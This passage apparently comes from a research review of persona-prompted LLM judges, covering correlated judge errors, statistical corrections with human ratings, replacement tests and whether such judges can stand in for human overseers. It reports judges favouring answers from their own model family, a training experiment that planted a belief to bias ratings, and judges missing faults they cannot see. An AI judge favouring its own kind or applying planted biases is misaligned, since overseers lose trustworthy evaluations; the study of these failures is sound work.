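| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | Model | 3 | 1.4 |

None of these panels varied the persona, and Kohli says persona prompts could change the correlation. The table also shows that a panel with more effective votes can be less accurate. The three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) shared many of their errors, but their majority vote was right on 93% of 400 pairs of answers. The ten small-model judges had 3.8 effective votes and were right on 60% of the same pairs, with ties counting as errors.

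Correlated errors can also mislead someone who uses a panel to compare two systems. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but the votes are not independent. In one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between the systems 79% of the time when they treated every vote as independent, and 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. A panel of personas would carry the same risk, and adding more personas would increase it.

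### Different personas or different models?

In the tutoring study, which offers a more direct comparison, changing the model changed the labels more than changing the persona did. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 825 remarks as the first expert, as the second expert and with no persona. Agreement between each model's three sets of labels ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 (Cohen's kappa). Different models with the same persona agreed less, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.64.

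More disagreement isn't always better, because a judge that answered at random would disagree with everyone. What matters for a vote is whether the judges' errors differ. The accuracy figures that He, Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-4o's two personas, before and after a debate about the remarks they labelled differently, are enough to work this out:

| | Second persona right | Second persona wrong |
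|---|---|---|
| First persona right | 317 | 15 |
| First persona wrong | 24 | 469 |

The error correlation in this table is 0.90, so the two personas together were equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. Nine judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.1. A debate between the personas also had little room to improve accuracy. They chose different labels for only 110 remarks, and one of them was right on just 39 of these. If the debate had always picked the right label when one persona had it, overall accuracy would have risen from the better persona's 41.3% to 43.2%, but the actual debate left it at 41.3%.

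This result comes from one pair of personas on one older model, and both personas describe education researchers working on the same project. Personas with less in common might share fewer errors. Civelli and colleagues found much lower agreement between left-wing and right-wing personas on attacks against political groups. But those personas differed because each was more protective of its own side, so the outcome of a vote would depend on how many of each the panel contained.

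Based on their comparison, He, Zhou and colleagues used six models from different companies for the main study and asked the experts to look at remarks on which the models disagreed. Varying the model doesn't fully solve the problem either, as the panels with two effective votes show. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and still 0.39 between judges from different companies.

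### More faults, but the same score

A panel's main benefit may be that its judges notice different faults, which voting on a single verdict hides. A developer often wants a list of what is wrong with a system, and a fault that only one judge notices can still go on the list. Diverse personas could be useful for this even if they don't improve the verdict.

Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, tested this with 32 personas, from a retired nurse to the chief technology officer of a large company. Each had a personality profile, a level of expertise and a changing emotional state that could include frustration or fatigue. Every judge held its own conversation with a chatbot on each of 15 tasks, instead of grading a fixed text, and kept a diary of problems and strengths. The researchers then merged entries that made the same point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the judges,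 and GPT-5.4 was the chatbot.

Four judges made 3.3 times as many distinct observations as one, but gave almost the same average score. Across panel sizes, the number of distinct observations $y$ from $N$ judges closely followed

$$y = 7.8\,N^{0.69}$$

Doubling the panel therefore produced about 60% more observations. The scores stabilized with fewer judges than the observations did. Jung and Na measured the scores' reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the panel's average reflects real differences between tasks rather than chance variation between judges. With eight judges, the correlation reached 0.77, which is 82% of its value with all 32, but those eight made only 42% of the full panel's observations.

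Most of this growth did not come from using different personas. Jung and Na repeated the whole experiment with 32 identical judges that had no persona:

| Judges | Reliability with personas | Reliability without personas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The number of distinct observations also grew at almost the same rate, with an exponent of 0.67 instead of 0.69. Separate conversations take different turns even when the judges are identical, so each one can reveal something new. A panel that grades the same fixed text doesn't have this variety, so it would probably gain less from extra judges.

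The exponent describes how fast the list grows, not how long it is, so personas could still make each conversation more productive. A smaller experiment on three of the tasks tested this, with eight judges in each version:

| Version | Observations per conversation | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Eight detailed personas | 13.2 | 0.087 |
| Eight simple personas | 9.0 | 0.160 |
| No persona | 8.6 | 0.164 |
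| The same agent eight times | 12.8 | 0.151 |

Simple personas, the kind most people use, added almost nothing. Detailed personas produced about 50% more observations than no persona, but repeating one agent did nearly as well as using eight different ones. The gain in observations per conversation therefore seems to come mostly from the detailed setup, which might include the diary and the memory of earlier turns, and less from the variety of personas. These counts don't show how often the repeated agent found the same faults again, so variety may still make the final list longer.

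The best evidence for using particular personas comes from comparing experts with novices. In the main experiment, expert personas recorded observations in 114 categories and novices in 60, although there was one more expert than novice. In a conversation about a service that kept timing out, the expert began with technical details that forced the chatbot to give a precise diagnosis, while the novice described the problem only in general terms. A persona that asks harder questions can find faults that would never appear in an easier conversation, but a judge that only reads a finished text can't use its expertise this way.

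More observations are useful only if they are correct, and Jung and Na did not check each one against a verified list of faults. They did show judges' diaries to people who had done the same tasks. Of these people, 41% said the AI had found problems they had missed, and 19% said they had found problems the AI had missed. A developer could use such a panel to collect possible faults, but would still need to check that each one is real.

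## Can persona ratings replace or reduce human ratings?

Only ratings from real people can reveal an error that every persona on a panel shares. Those ratings are expensive, so researchers want to know whether a model can replace them or at least reduce the number needed. That depends mainly on how precise the result has to be.

### The case for replacement

The strongest evidence for replacement comes from *From Fallback to Frontline*, which tested perspective-taking rather than role-play. Models read a comment and a definition of toxic language, then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call the comment toxic. Good results on this task don't show that a judge answering as a member of the group would do as well.

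The test used 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people had said whether they found each comment toxic. The models and other people estimated the share of each group who did. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate these shares.

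The researchers also compared the models with people who simply gave their own opinion. One model estimate of the share of women who would object was about as accurate as asking three to five women directly. To explain this, the researchers split the expected squared error of an average of $k$ answers into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{1-\gamma}{k}V$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias, $V$ is the variance of a single answer, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the errors of different answers. Collecting more answers reduces only the last part. If randomly chosen members of a group report their own views, their answers have no bias and their errors are independent, so the error is just $V/k$. A model's answers vary much less, but asking it more times does not reduce its bias.

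Suppose 40% of a group object to a comment. If one randomly chosen member's answer, coded as 1 or 0, is used to estimate that share, the estimate has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Suppose a model's estimates average 64%, a bias of 0.24, and have a variance of 0.0024. Their mean squared error is 0.24² + 0.0024 = 0.06, the same as for the average answer of four randomly chosen members (0.24 / 4).

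| Source of the estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One group member | 0.24 |
| Four group members | 0.06 |
| The model, asked once | 0.06 |
| The model, asked 100 times | 0.058 |
| 100 group members | 0.0024 |

A model can therefore be worth four people and still be wrong by 24 percentage points, and a hundred people would be much more accurate. How many people it is worth also depends on how divided the group is. If 95% of the group objected, one person's answer would have a variance of only 0.0475, so a model with the same squared error of 0.06 would be worth less than one person.

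*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) also found that a model's value varies by question. It measured how many people's records a conventional algorithm would need to predict an outcome as well as the model did. The lower bound was 590 records for homeownership but only 41 for another outcome.

Letting a model reason before it answers can make its estimate worse. The reasoning traces in *From Fallback to Frontline* show models judging whether a comment met the definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would call it toxic. For a comment that called all men trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic. The true figure was 89%.

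Reasoning lowered the estimates of several models, and whether this helped depended on their estimates without reasoning. Qwen3 8B improved because its average estimate for non-binary people had been 79%, well above the true 63%, while Qwen3 32B got worse because its average of 61% was already slightly too low.

The main comparison is also weak evidence of whether models can predict how groups differ. Women and non-binary people judged the comments almost alike, so a model could do well by estimating how toxic a comment would seem to people in general. To check this, the researchers correlated the estimated difference between two groups' ratings of each comment with the real difference. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people, though the correlations were only about 0.35. For men and non-binary people, estimates by members of each group reached 0.31, while three of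 the reasoning models reached only 0.05 to 0.08.

The researchers therefore recommend human raters for small, close-knit groups and regular human checks elsewhere. They tested only ratings of toxicity and of the safety of chatbot conversations. They looked at each group's average view, not how its members' views vary. They also note that some decisions require the people affected to take part, however accurate the model is.

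### Precise estimates of the wrong value

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested role-play against a stricter standard. They took 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN and estimated the average rating in each of three age groups. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each estimate and checked whether it contained the average of all the human ratings from that group. The share of intervals that do is called the method's coverage, and it should be about 95%.

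GPT-5.2 rated the texts with no persona, with a persona matching the rater's demographics, or with no persona but a few examples of human ratings. Two further methods corrected a model's ratings using 200 of the human ones. The averages across the age groups, over 20 trials, were:

| Method | Politeness: coverage | Politeness: average error (points) | Offensiveness: coverage | Offensiveness: average error (points) |
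|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 88.3% | 7.5 | 11.7% | 20.1 |
| Persona | 93.3% | 7.0 | 13.3% | 19.7 |
| Examples of human ratings | 91.7% | 7.5 | 53.3% | 14.2 |
| Correction, random human sample | 95.0% | 6.4 | 95.0% | 3.9 |
| Correction, adaptive human sample | 93.3% | 7.1 | 95.0% | 6.0 |

On offensiveness, the persona hardly improved on the plain prompt, and the examples helped much more. The persona's effect was inconsistent across the study's eight models. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average error on offensiveness from 28.9 to 48.4 points, while examples lowered that error to 5.3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the persona lowered the average error on politeness from 12.0 to 6.6 points.

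The low coverage comes from bias. An ordinary confidence interval allows only for random error, so each extra persona rating narrows the interval without moving it closer to the truth. Suppose a judge's ratings are 0.4 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1:

| Number of persona ratings | Interval extends either side by | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 87% |
| 25 | 0.39 | 48% |
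| 100 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0% |

High coverage can therefore just mean that the intervals are wide. The persona's coverage on politeness was 93.3%, but it was only 55% in another test by Mehrotra and colleagues, which used all of the model's ratings and included gender, race and education as well as age.

The same reasoning explains how a model's estimate can be as accurate as several people's ratings even though persona ratings almost never give a valid interval. A biased but steady model can be more accurate than three or four human answers because so few answers leave a lot of random error. Averaging hundreds of ratings removes most of that error, so the comparison then depends mainly on the model's bias.

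The two studies also used different prompts. One asked for a percentage and defined toxicity in detail, while the other asked for a rating in character. Neither study tried both kinds of prompt on the same texts, so it is unclear how much of the difference in their results comes from role-play.

### Correcting the average

If a researcher knew how far the persona ratings were off on average, correcting the average would be simple. Prediction-powered inference estimates the error from a small sample of texts that people have also rated. For example, to find how offensive women consider 10,000 comments:

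1. The judge rates all 10,000 comments as a woman. Its average is 3.4.
2. Women rate a random sample of 200 of the comments. Their average is 2.9.
3. The judge's average on the same 200 comments is 3.3, so its ratings are about 0.4 too high.
4. The corrected estimate is 3.4 + (2.9 − 3.3) = 3.0.

The answer is 3.0 rather than the women's own average of 2.9 because the 200 comments seem slightly milder than the full set. The judge gave those 200 an average rating of 3.3, compared with 3.4 for all the comments.

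In general, if the judge gives text $x$ the rating $f(x)$ and people give it the rating $y$, the estimate from $N$ texts in the full set and $n$ in the human-rated sample is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i - f(x_i)\right]$$

If a judge rates everything too high, the first term rises and the second falls by the same amount, so the bias cancels whether or not the judge has a persona. For each model, Mehrotra and colleagues applied the correction to ratings from whichever of the three prompts had the best coverage, so the good results for correction are not specifically evidence for personas.

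The quality of the judge still affects how many human ratings the researcher needs. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures this by effective sample size, the number of human ratings that would give an equally narrow interval without the model. A good judge increases it, but a poor one can reduce it by adding noise. Later versions of the method therefore multiply the judge's ratings by a weight $\lambda$:

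$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i - \lambda f(x_i)\right]$$

Setting $\lambda$ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting $\lambda$ = 0 gives the average of the human ratings alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses such weights to rank models. A weight near 0 mostly removes the ratings of a judge that contributes little.

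If the judge rates far more texts than people do and the weight is the best possible one, the effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. For 200 human ratings, this gives:

| Correlation with human ratings | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 211 |
| 0.43 | 245 |
| 0.60 | 313 |
| 0.90 | 1,053 |

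The first two correlations come from *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 as persona judges of chatbot safety. Under this formula, a judge saves a share $r^2$ of the human ratings, so GPT-5's ratings would save about 18%. Without the weight, they might even make the estimate less precise. If they varied as much as the human ratings, the original correction would reduce the effective sample size from 200 to about 175.

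At these correlations, persona ratings can slightly reduce the number of human ratings needed but can't replace most of them. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the number needed by 81%, but it is much harder to reach on tasks where people disagree with each other.

### When the raters are not the right people

The correction relies on the human ratings being a random sample from the population of interest. Often they are not. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the general public, and some drop out or skip disturbing texts. Guerdan and colleagues developed a method that allows for both problems:

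$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat\mu(W_i,\hat Y_i) + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat\alpha_j\left[Y_j - \hat\mu(W_j,\hat Y_j)\right]$$

The first sum covers $N_t$ rater-text pairs from the target population, such as a chatbot's users and the answers they receive. The second covers $N_s$ pairs whose raters the researcher recruited. $W$ describes the rater and the text, $\hat Y$ is the persona rating, and $Y$ is the human rating.

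The predictor $\hat\mu$ is a separate model trained to predict a human rating from $W$ and the persona rating $\hat Y$. The weight $\hat\alpha$ is larger for kinds of rater and text that are rarer among the completed ratings than in the target population, and it is 0 when the person gave no rating.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are over 50, but only 20% of the raters are. Younger users would rate its answers 2 on average and older users 4, so the true average is 3. The predictor is right about younger users but predicts 3 for older ones, so the first sum, its average prediction across all users, is 2.5.

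The correct weight for an older rater is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Older raters make up 20% of the pool and the predictor is 1 too low for each of them, so the second sum is 0.2 × 2.5 × 1 = 0.5. The estimate is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.0, which is correct.

| Predictor | Weights | Estimate (truth: 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about older people | Correct | 3.0 |
| Correct | Wrong (1 for everyone) | 3.0 |
| Wrong about older people | Wrong (1 for everyone) | 2.7 |

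Statisticians call such a method doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either the predictor or the weights are correct. If the predictor is correct, there is no error left for the second sum to correct, so the weights don't matter. The second sum corrects any errors in the predictor as long as the weights are correct. The ordinary correction weights everyone equally, so it would give 2.7 with this predictor.

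In practice, neither part is exactly right. The theory requires the product of their errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N_t}$ as the sample grows. For 10,000 texts, $1/\sqrt{N_t}$ is 0.01. As a rough guide, each part could then have an error of about 0.1, or one could have a larger error if the other had a smaller one.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets while varying the mismatch between raters and target population, the dropout rate and the quality of the personas. One dataset was fully synthetic. PRISM contained real chatbot conversations, but with ratings from GPT-5 standing in for human ones. DICES had real conversations and real human safety ratings. In the main tests, the researchers created the persona ratings by adding errors to the reference ratings, which let them control the personas' quality. Average coverage, which should have been 95%, was:

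| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted prediction-powered correction | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Improved version of that correction (RePPI) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Human ratings alone did almost as badly as persona ratings, because the sample of people was biased too. The doubly robust method was much better, but on the only dataset with real human ratings, its intervals missed the true value 14% of the time. It also worked better than RePPI with real personas from four models, and coverage was better for models whose ratings correlated more with human ratings.

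The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- People with the same recorded characteristics would give the same text the same average rating in both populations.
- Every kind of rater and text in the target population also appears in the human-rated sample.
- Each kind of rater has some chance of completing the rating.
- Among people with the same recorded characteristics who see the same text, dropping out is unrelated to the rating they would have given.

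The assumption about recorded characteristics is hard to meet when the only characteristics recorded are demographics, which explain little about how people rate. Older crowdworkers may judge medical advice differently from older patients, and knowing their age would not correct for that. Every kind of rater must also appear in the sample, which rules out the most tempting use of a persona, supplying the views of a group that nobody has asked.

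### Where to spend the human ratings

A random sample contains few people from small groups. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore tried choosing whom to ask as the ratings came in. They collected the first 100 of their 200 human ratings at random and trained a simple model to predict the judge's squared error from a rater's demographics. They then collected the rest in three batches, favouring people for whom the predicted error was large. To avoid distorting the averages, they weighted each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one with a 40% chance counted 2.5 times.

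On offensiveness, this gave the oldest group more ratings and a slightly more accurate estimate, but the other estimates became less accurate:

| Age group | Human ratings, random | Human ratings, adaptive | Average error, random | Average error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 35–49 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

The youngest group lost only about two ratings, so its extra error probably comes from the unequal weights rather than the smaller sample. On politeness, the oldest group improved more, with its error falling from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average across all groups again got slightly worse. The researchers present the method as a way to help groups that the model represents badly, not as a general improvement.

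Adaptive sampling also doesn't reliably find those groups. In the persona experiment by Occhipinti and colleagues, which used offensiveness ratings from the same source, the judges' fidelity fell most for Black raters. Yet adaptive sampling collected an average of only 6.8 ratings from Black raters, compared with 9.0 under random sampling. One possible reason is that the first 100 ratings would usually include only four or five from Black raters, which is very little to learn from.

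On a dataset of sarcastic replies, where the judge was clearly less accurate for Black raters, the method increased their ratings from 22.9 to 31.7 and slightly reduced the error. On two other datasets, about irony and hate speech, the judge's errors did not differ reliably between groups, so the method had no difference to exploit. It therefore makes sense to check for such a difference in the first batch before choosing between random and adaptive sampling.

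### When can a model take a rater's place?

A corrected average doesn't show which individual ratings are wrong. Someone who needs a label for every text, for example to train a moderation filter, has to decide whether the model's labels are good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rule for this decision. It requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

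1. Leave out one person and treat the others as the reference.
2. For each text, check whether the model or the omitted person agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model does at least nearly as well as that person, allowing for a margin that reflects the cost of human work.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
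5. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

A model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces, because the test allows a margin. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. Suppose the model agrees with the other raters at least as well as an expert does on 85% of texts, and the expert agrees with them at least as well as the model does on 90%. The model is 5 points behind, but the margin for experts is 20 points, so it wins if there are enough texts.

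Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some prompt. But passing on one question didn't guarantee passing on a related one. When labelling images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape.

The original test needs the same people to label many of the same texts, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by drawing three human labels for each text, replacing one with the model's label and measuring how much agreement falls. The model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and can rise to almost 0.44, so agreement can fall to about 0.56.

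The newer test also gave mixed results, even though it included recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But even random labels can pass when people hardly agree with each other, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

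Neither study tested demographic personas, and both tests can misjudge them. For tasks with fixed categories, a judge does best on the original test by always giving the majority's label, so the test could fail a persona that accurately reproduced a minority's view and pass a judge that ignored that view. Omar and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed.

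They suggest running the test separately within each group, which would suit a demographic persona much better. But every text would then need at least three ratings from members of the group. In POPQUORN, many texts have only one rating from a Black or Asian rater, so researchers would have to collect more human ratings before they could test whether the persona can replace them.

Passing the test also shows only that the model can replace one typical rater, not a large sample of raters. A model whose ratings are slightly too high may pass and still give misleading averages over thousands of texts. If three people label a random sample of 100 texts for the test, a researcher can also use their 300 ratings to correct those averages.

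## Can a persona-prompted judge stand in for a human overseer?

A model that passes a replacement test can take one rater's place on one kind of text, but an overseer does more than rate texts. A nurse who oversees a medical advice chatbot, for example, scores samples of its answers against a guideline. She may also notice that the chatbot has begun to recommend a particular brand, something the guideline doesn't cover. She decides whether it may discuss drug doses at all, and she has to justify that decision if a patient comes to harm.

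A human overseer rates ordinary outputs, notices failures that nobody specified in advance, and decides what is acceptable and takes responsibility for that decision. Nearly all the evidence on personas concerns ratings.

### A new prompt for the same model

An LLM judge that reads text $x$ under persona $z$ gives verdict $v$ with probability

$$p_\theta(v \mid z, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. Changing the persona changes $z$ and leaves $\theta$ alone. A persona can shift the verdict a long way by drawing on different parts of what the model has learned, but it adds no training, and a bias that comes from training may persist under every persona.

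Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that models' trained beliefs biased their ratings of arguments, even under direct instructions. They asked 15 models to rate how persuasive an argument was on a scale of 1 to 7. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither sentence offers any evidence. Across the models, agreement with trained beliefs alone raised the average score by up to 3.4 points.

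The researchers tried four wordings of the prompt, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation. When a model gave a bare assertion a high score, its written reasoning usually acknowledged the missing evidence.

One objection is that these scores might be reasonable because truth makes a claim more persuasive. To test this, the researchers trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, so no facts about the person could justify its scores. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were smaller, about 1 to 1.7 points, but they show that training can plant a belief that later distorts a judgment.

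A second bias favours a model's relatives. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four open-weight families compared answers written by models from the same four families, in 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers. If $P(j,c)$ is the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, the same-family preference of family $f$ is

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne f} P(j,f)$$

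A judge's preference for its own model family can be measured by comparing its support for that family's answers with other judges' support for the same answers, so a family gains nothing just by writing better answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a preference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. The average fell only to 6.3 with a neutral system prompt, and controlling for human ratings of quality did not shrink the preference. Text from the judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to the judge per word piece, which may explain part of the preference.

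Neither study reports results with personas. A persona such as "impartial debate coach" resembles the instruction to judge rhetoric alone, so it would probably also fail to remove the first bias, but this is an inference. It is also an inference that a judge told to be a nurse would still favour models from its own family.

A single line about identity in the system prompt can reverse a model's bias, which is one reason to doubt that inference. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to assign positive and negative words to the names of rival models. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini on 94.3% of the words when the system prompt said it was ChatGPT, but on only 0.2% when the prompt said it was Gemini. An added instruction to be neutral left Gemini's own bias unchanged. These preferences concerned names, whereas the judges in the family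 study compared answers, so a persona might redirect one kind of favouritism and leave the other in place. Repeating the family experiment with personas would test this.

### Rating ordinary outputs

Persona judges got their best result in the most direct test of them as overseers, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim about COVID-19 over three rounds, and a judge then decided whether the claim was true. The human judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o also judged the claims, either without a persona or with one based on the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of these people.

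| Judge | Accuracy after a debate | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o, persona | 78.5% | 66.1% |

The persona judge was more accurate than the people it imitated, but it agreed with them no more often than the plain judge did. Two judges who are both usually right will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If the errors here were unrelated, the plain judge, with 69.8% accuracy, would agree with people on about 58% of the claims (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302), and the persona judge, with 78.5% accuracy, on about 61%. The plain judge's actual agreement was 10 points above its expected level, while the persona judge's was only 5 points above. By this rough estimate, the persona made the judge's errors less like people's errors.

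In a second arrangement, where a single adviser argued for one side and was right half the time, the persona did increase agreement with the human judges, from 52.2% to 64.7%. Whether a persona reproduces someone's judgment may thus depend on what else the judge reads.

For an overseer whose job is to find the truth, accuracy matters more than resemblance to humans. But the gain of almost nine points comes from one model and 121 claims, and the study had no placebo persona. The claims also had established answers. In a separate debate test by Zahraei and colleagues, judges gave higher scores to the speaker on the true side even when both speeches had the same structure. This tendency would help on questions whose answers the model has learned correctly and hurt where it has learned something false. It can't explain the whole gain, since GPT-4o had the same training with and without the persona.

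### Noticing what nobody specified

People often give a judge a role such as "safety auditor" so that it checks for more problems. If the role description lists those problems, someone has already specified what to check. Detecting a fault that the instructions leave out is a harder test, and the judge's success depends heavily on what other information it is given.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that had to answer from three retrieved passages. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages did not give the cost. In three runs, a judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

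Information theory describes this limit. Let $W$ be the material an answer had to respect, $O$ the answer and $V$ the verdict. If the judge can learn about $W$ only through $O$, then

$$I(W;V) \le I(W;O)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A fixed persona contains no information about the particular case, so it cannot raise this limit. The judge's general knowledge gives it a second way to learn about $W$, and an expert persona might help it use that knowledge, although expert personas have rarely made judges more accurate.

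A better model didn't make up for the missing material either. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on a benchmark for checking claims against documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents (guessing gives 50%) and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The study did not test personas, so applying its result to them is an inference based on how the judge receives its information.

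Acting on an uninformed judge's reports can also do harm. In one experiment, a model revised its answers after feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without feedback, it met 87% of them. These measurements are more convincing than the paper's theory, since only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the standard they had set in advance.

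Personas are more likely to help when the judge can investigate. The expert personas in Jung and Na's experiment found more kinds of problems than novices because they asked the chatbot harder questions. A human overseer can go further by requesting a missing document, calling a patient or asking a colleague whether something looks odd. An AI agent with the right tools could do some of this, but the tools and the permission to use them would matter more than the persona.

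Giving one model several personas does not solve the problem, because the judges on a panel share many of their errors. An ordinary accuracy test cannot show whether a judge notices unspecified failures, since its labels cover only failures that someone thought to label. A developer could ask an outside team to plant faults that the persona's author doesn't know about, then count how many the judge reports with and without the persona. This test would still cover only faults that the outside team can imagine.

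### Deciding what is acceptable

People still have to decide what is acceptable when a judge is given a persona, and whoever writes the persona makes part of that decision. Judging by the larger models that Civelli and colleagues tested, a moderation team that chose left-wing personas over right-wing ones would protect Democrats more and Republicans less. The team would have to justify that choice to the people it affects, because the judge didn't make it.

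There is still a practical case for using models in place of people. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers, reports and products that proposed replacing human participants with language models. Fourteen cited speed or scale, eight cited cost, eight cited more diverse data and six cited protecting people from harm. One paper estimated that a model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on a popular crowdsourcing site. Several proposals presented simulation as a way to include groups that researchers find hard to recruit. In content moderation, a model judge could also spare people from reading thousands of disturbing posts.

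Another attraction of a model judge is that it doesn't get tired and can apply the same prompt to every item, but this doesn't guarantee that it will apply the same standard. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers they showed their judges, the judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time.

Agnew and colleagues reply that simulation removes the power that participation gives people. A participant can withhold data, leave the study, object to how it treats people, or report it to a regulator or journalist. When participants are simulated, the developer keeps these powers. The researchers find this especially troubling for groups with a history of exclusion, because simulation is proposed as a remedy for that exclusion but continues it.

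This objection would stand even if a persona predicted a group's ratings perfectly, because knowing how people would vote is different from letting them vote, particularly if they might want to change the question. Agnew and colleagues separate this argument from practical problems that better models may solve, such as inventing facts or struggling to represent minority views.

The objection is weaker where human participants already have little power. Someone paid to label 200 posts may never learn what the labels are for, and replacing them mostly takes away paid work. Agnew and colleagues also criticise such shallow participation, and they accept that some communities may want to give up their role, provided someone asks them first. The objection matters most when people are setting a rule, and less when a judge applies a rule that the people affected helped write and can still challenge.

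*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly concludes that models can complement human participants in research but not replace them.

### What EU law requires

Where the law requires human oversight, a persona cannot satisfy it by describing a human. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of its rule on oversight. Providers must design these systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

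- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and "unexpected performance";
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

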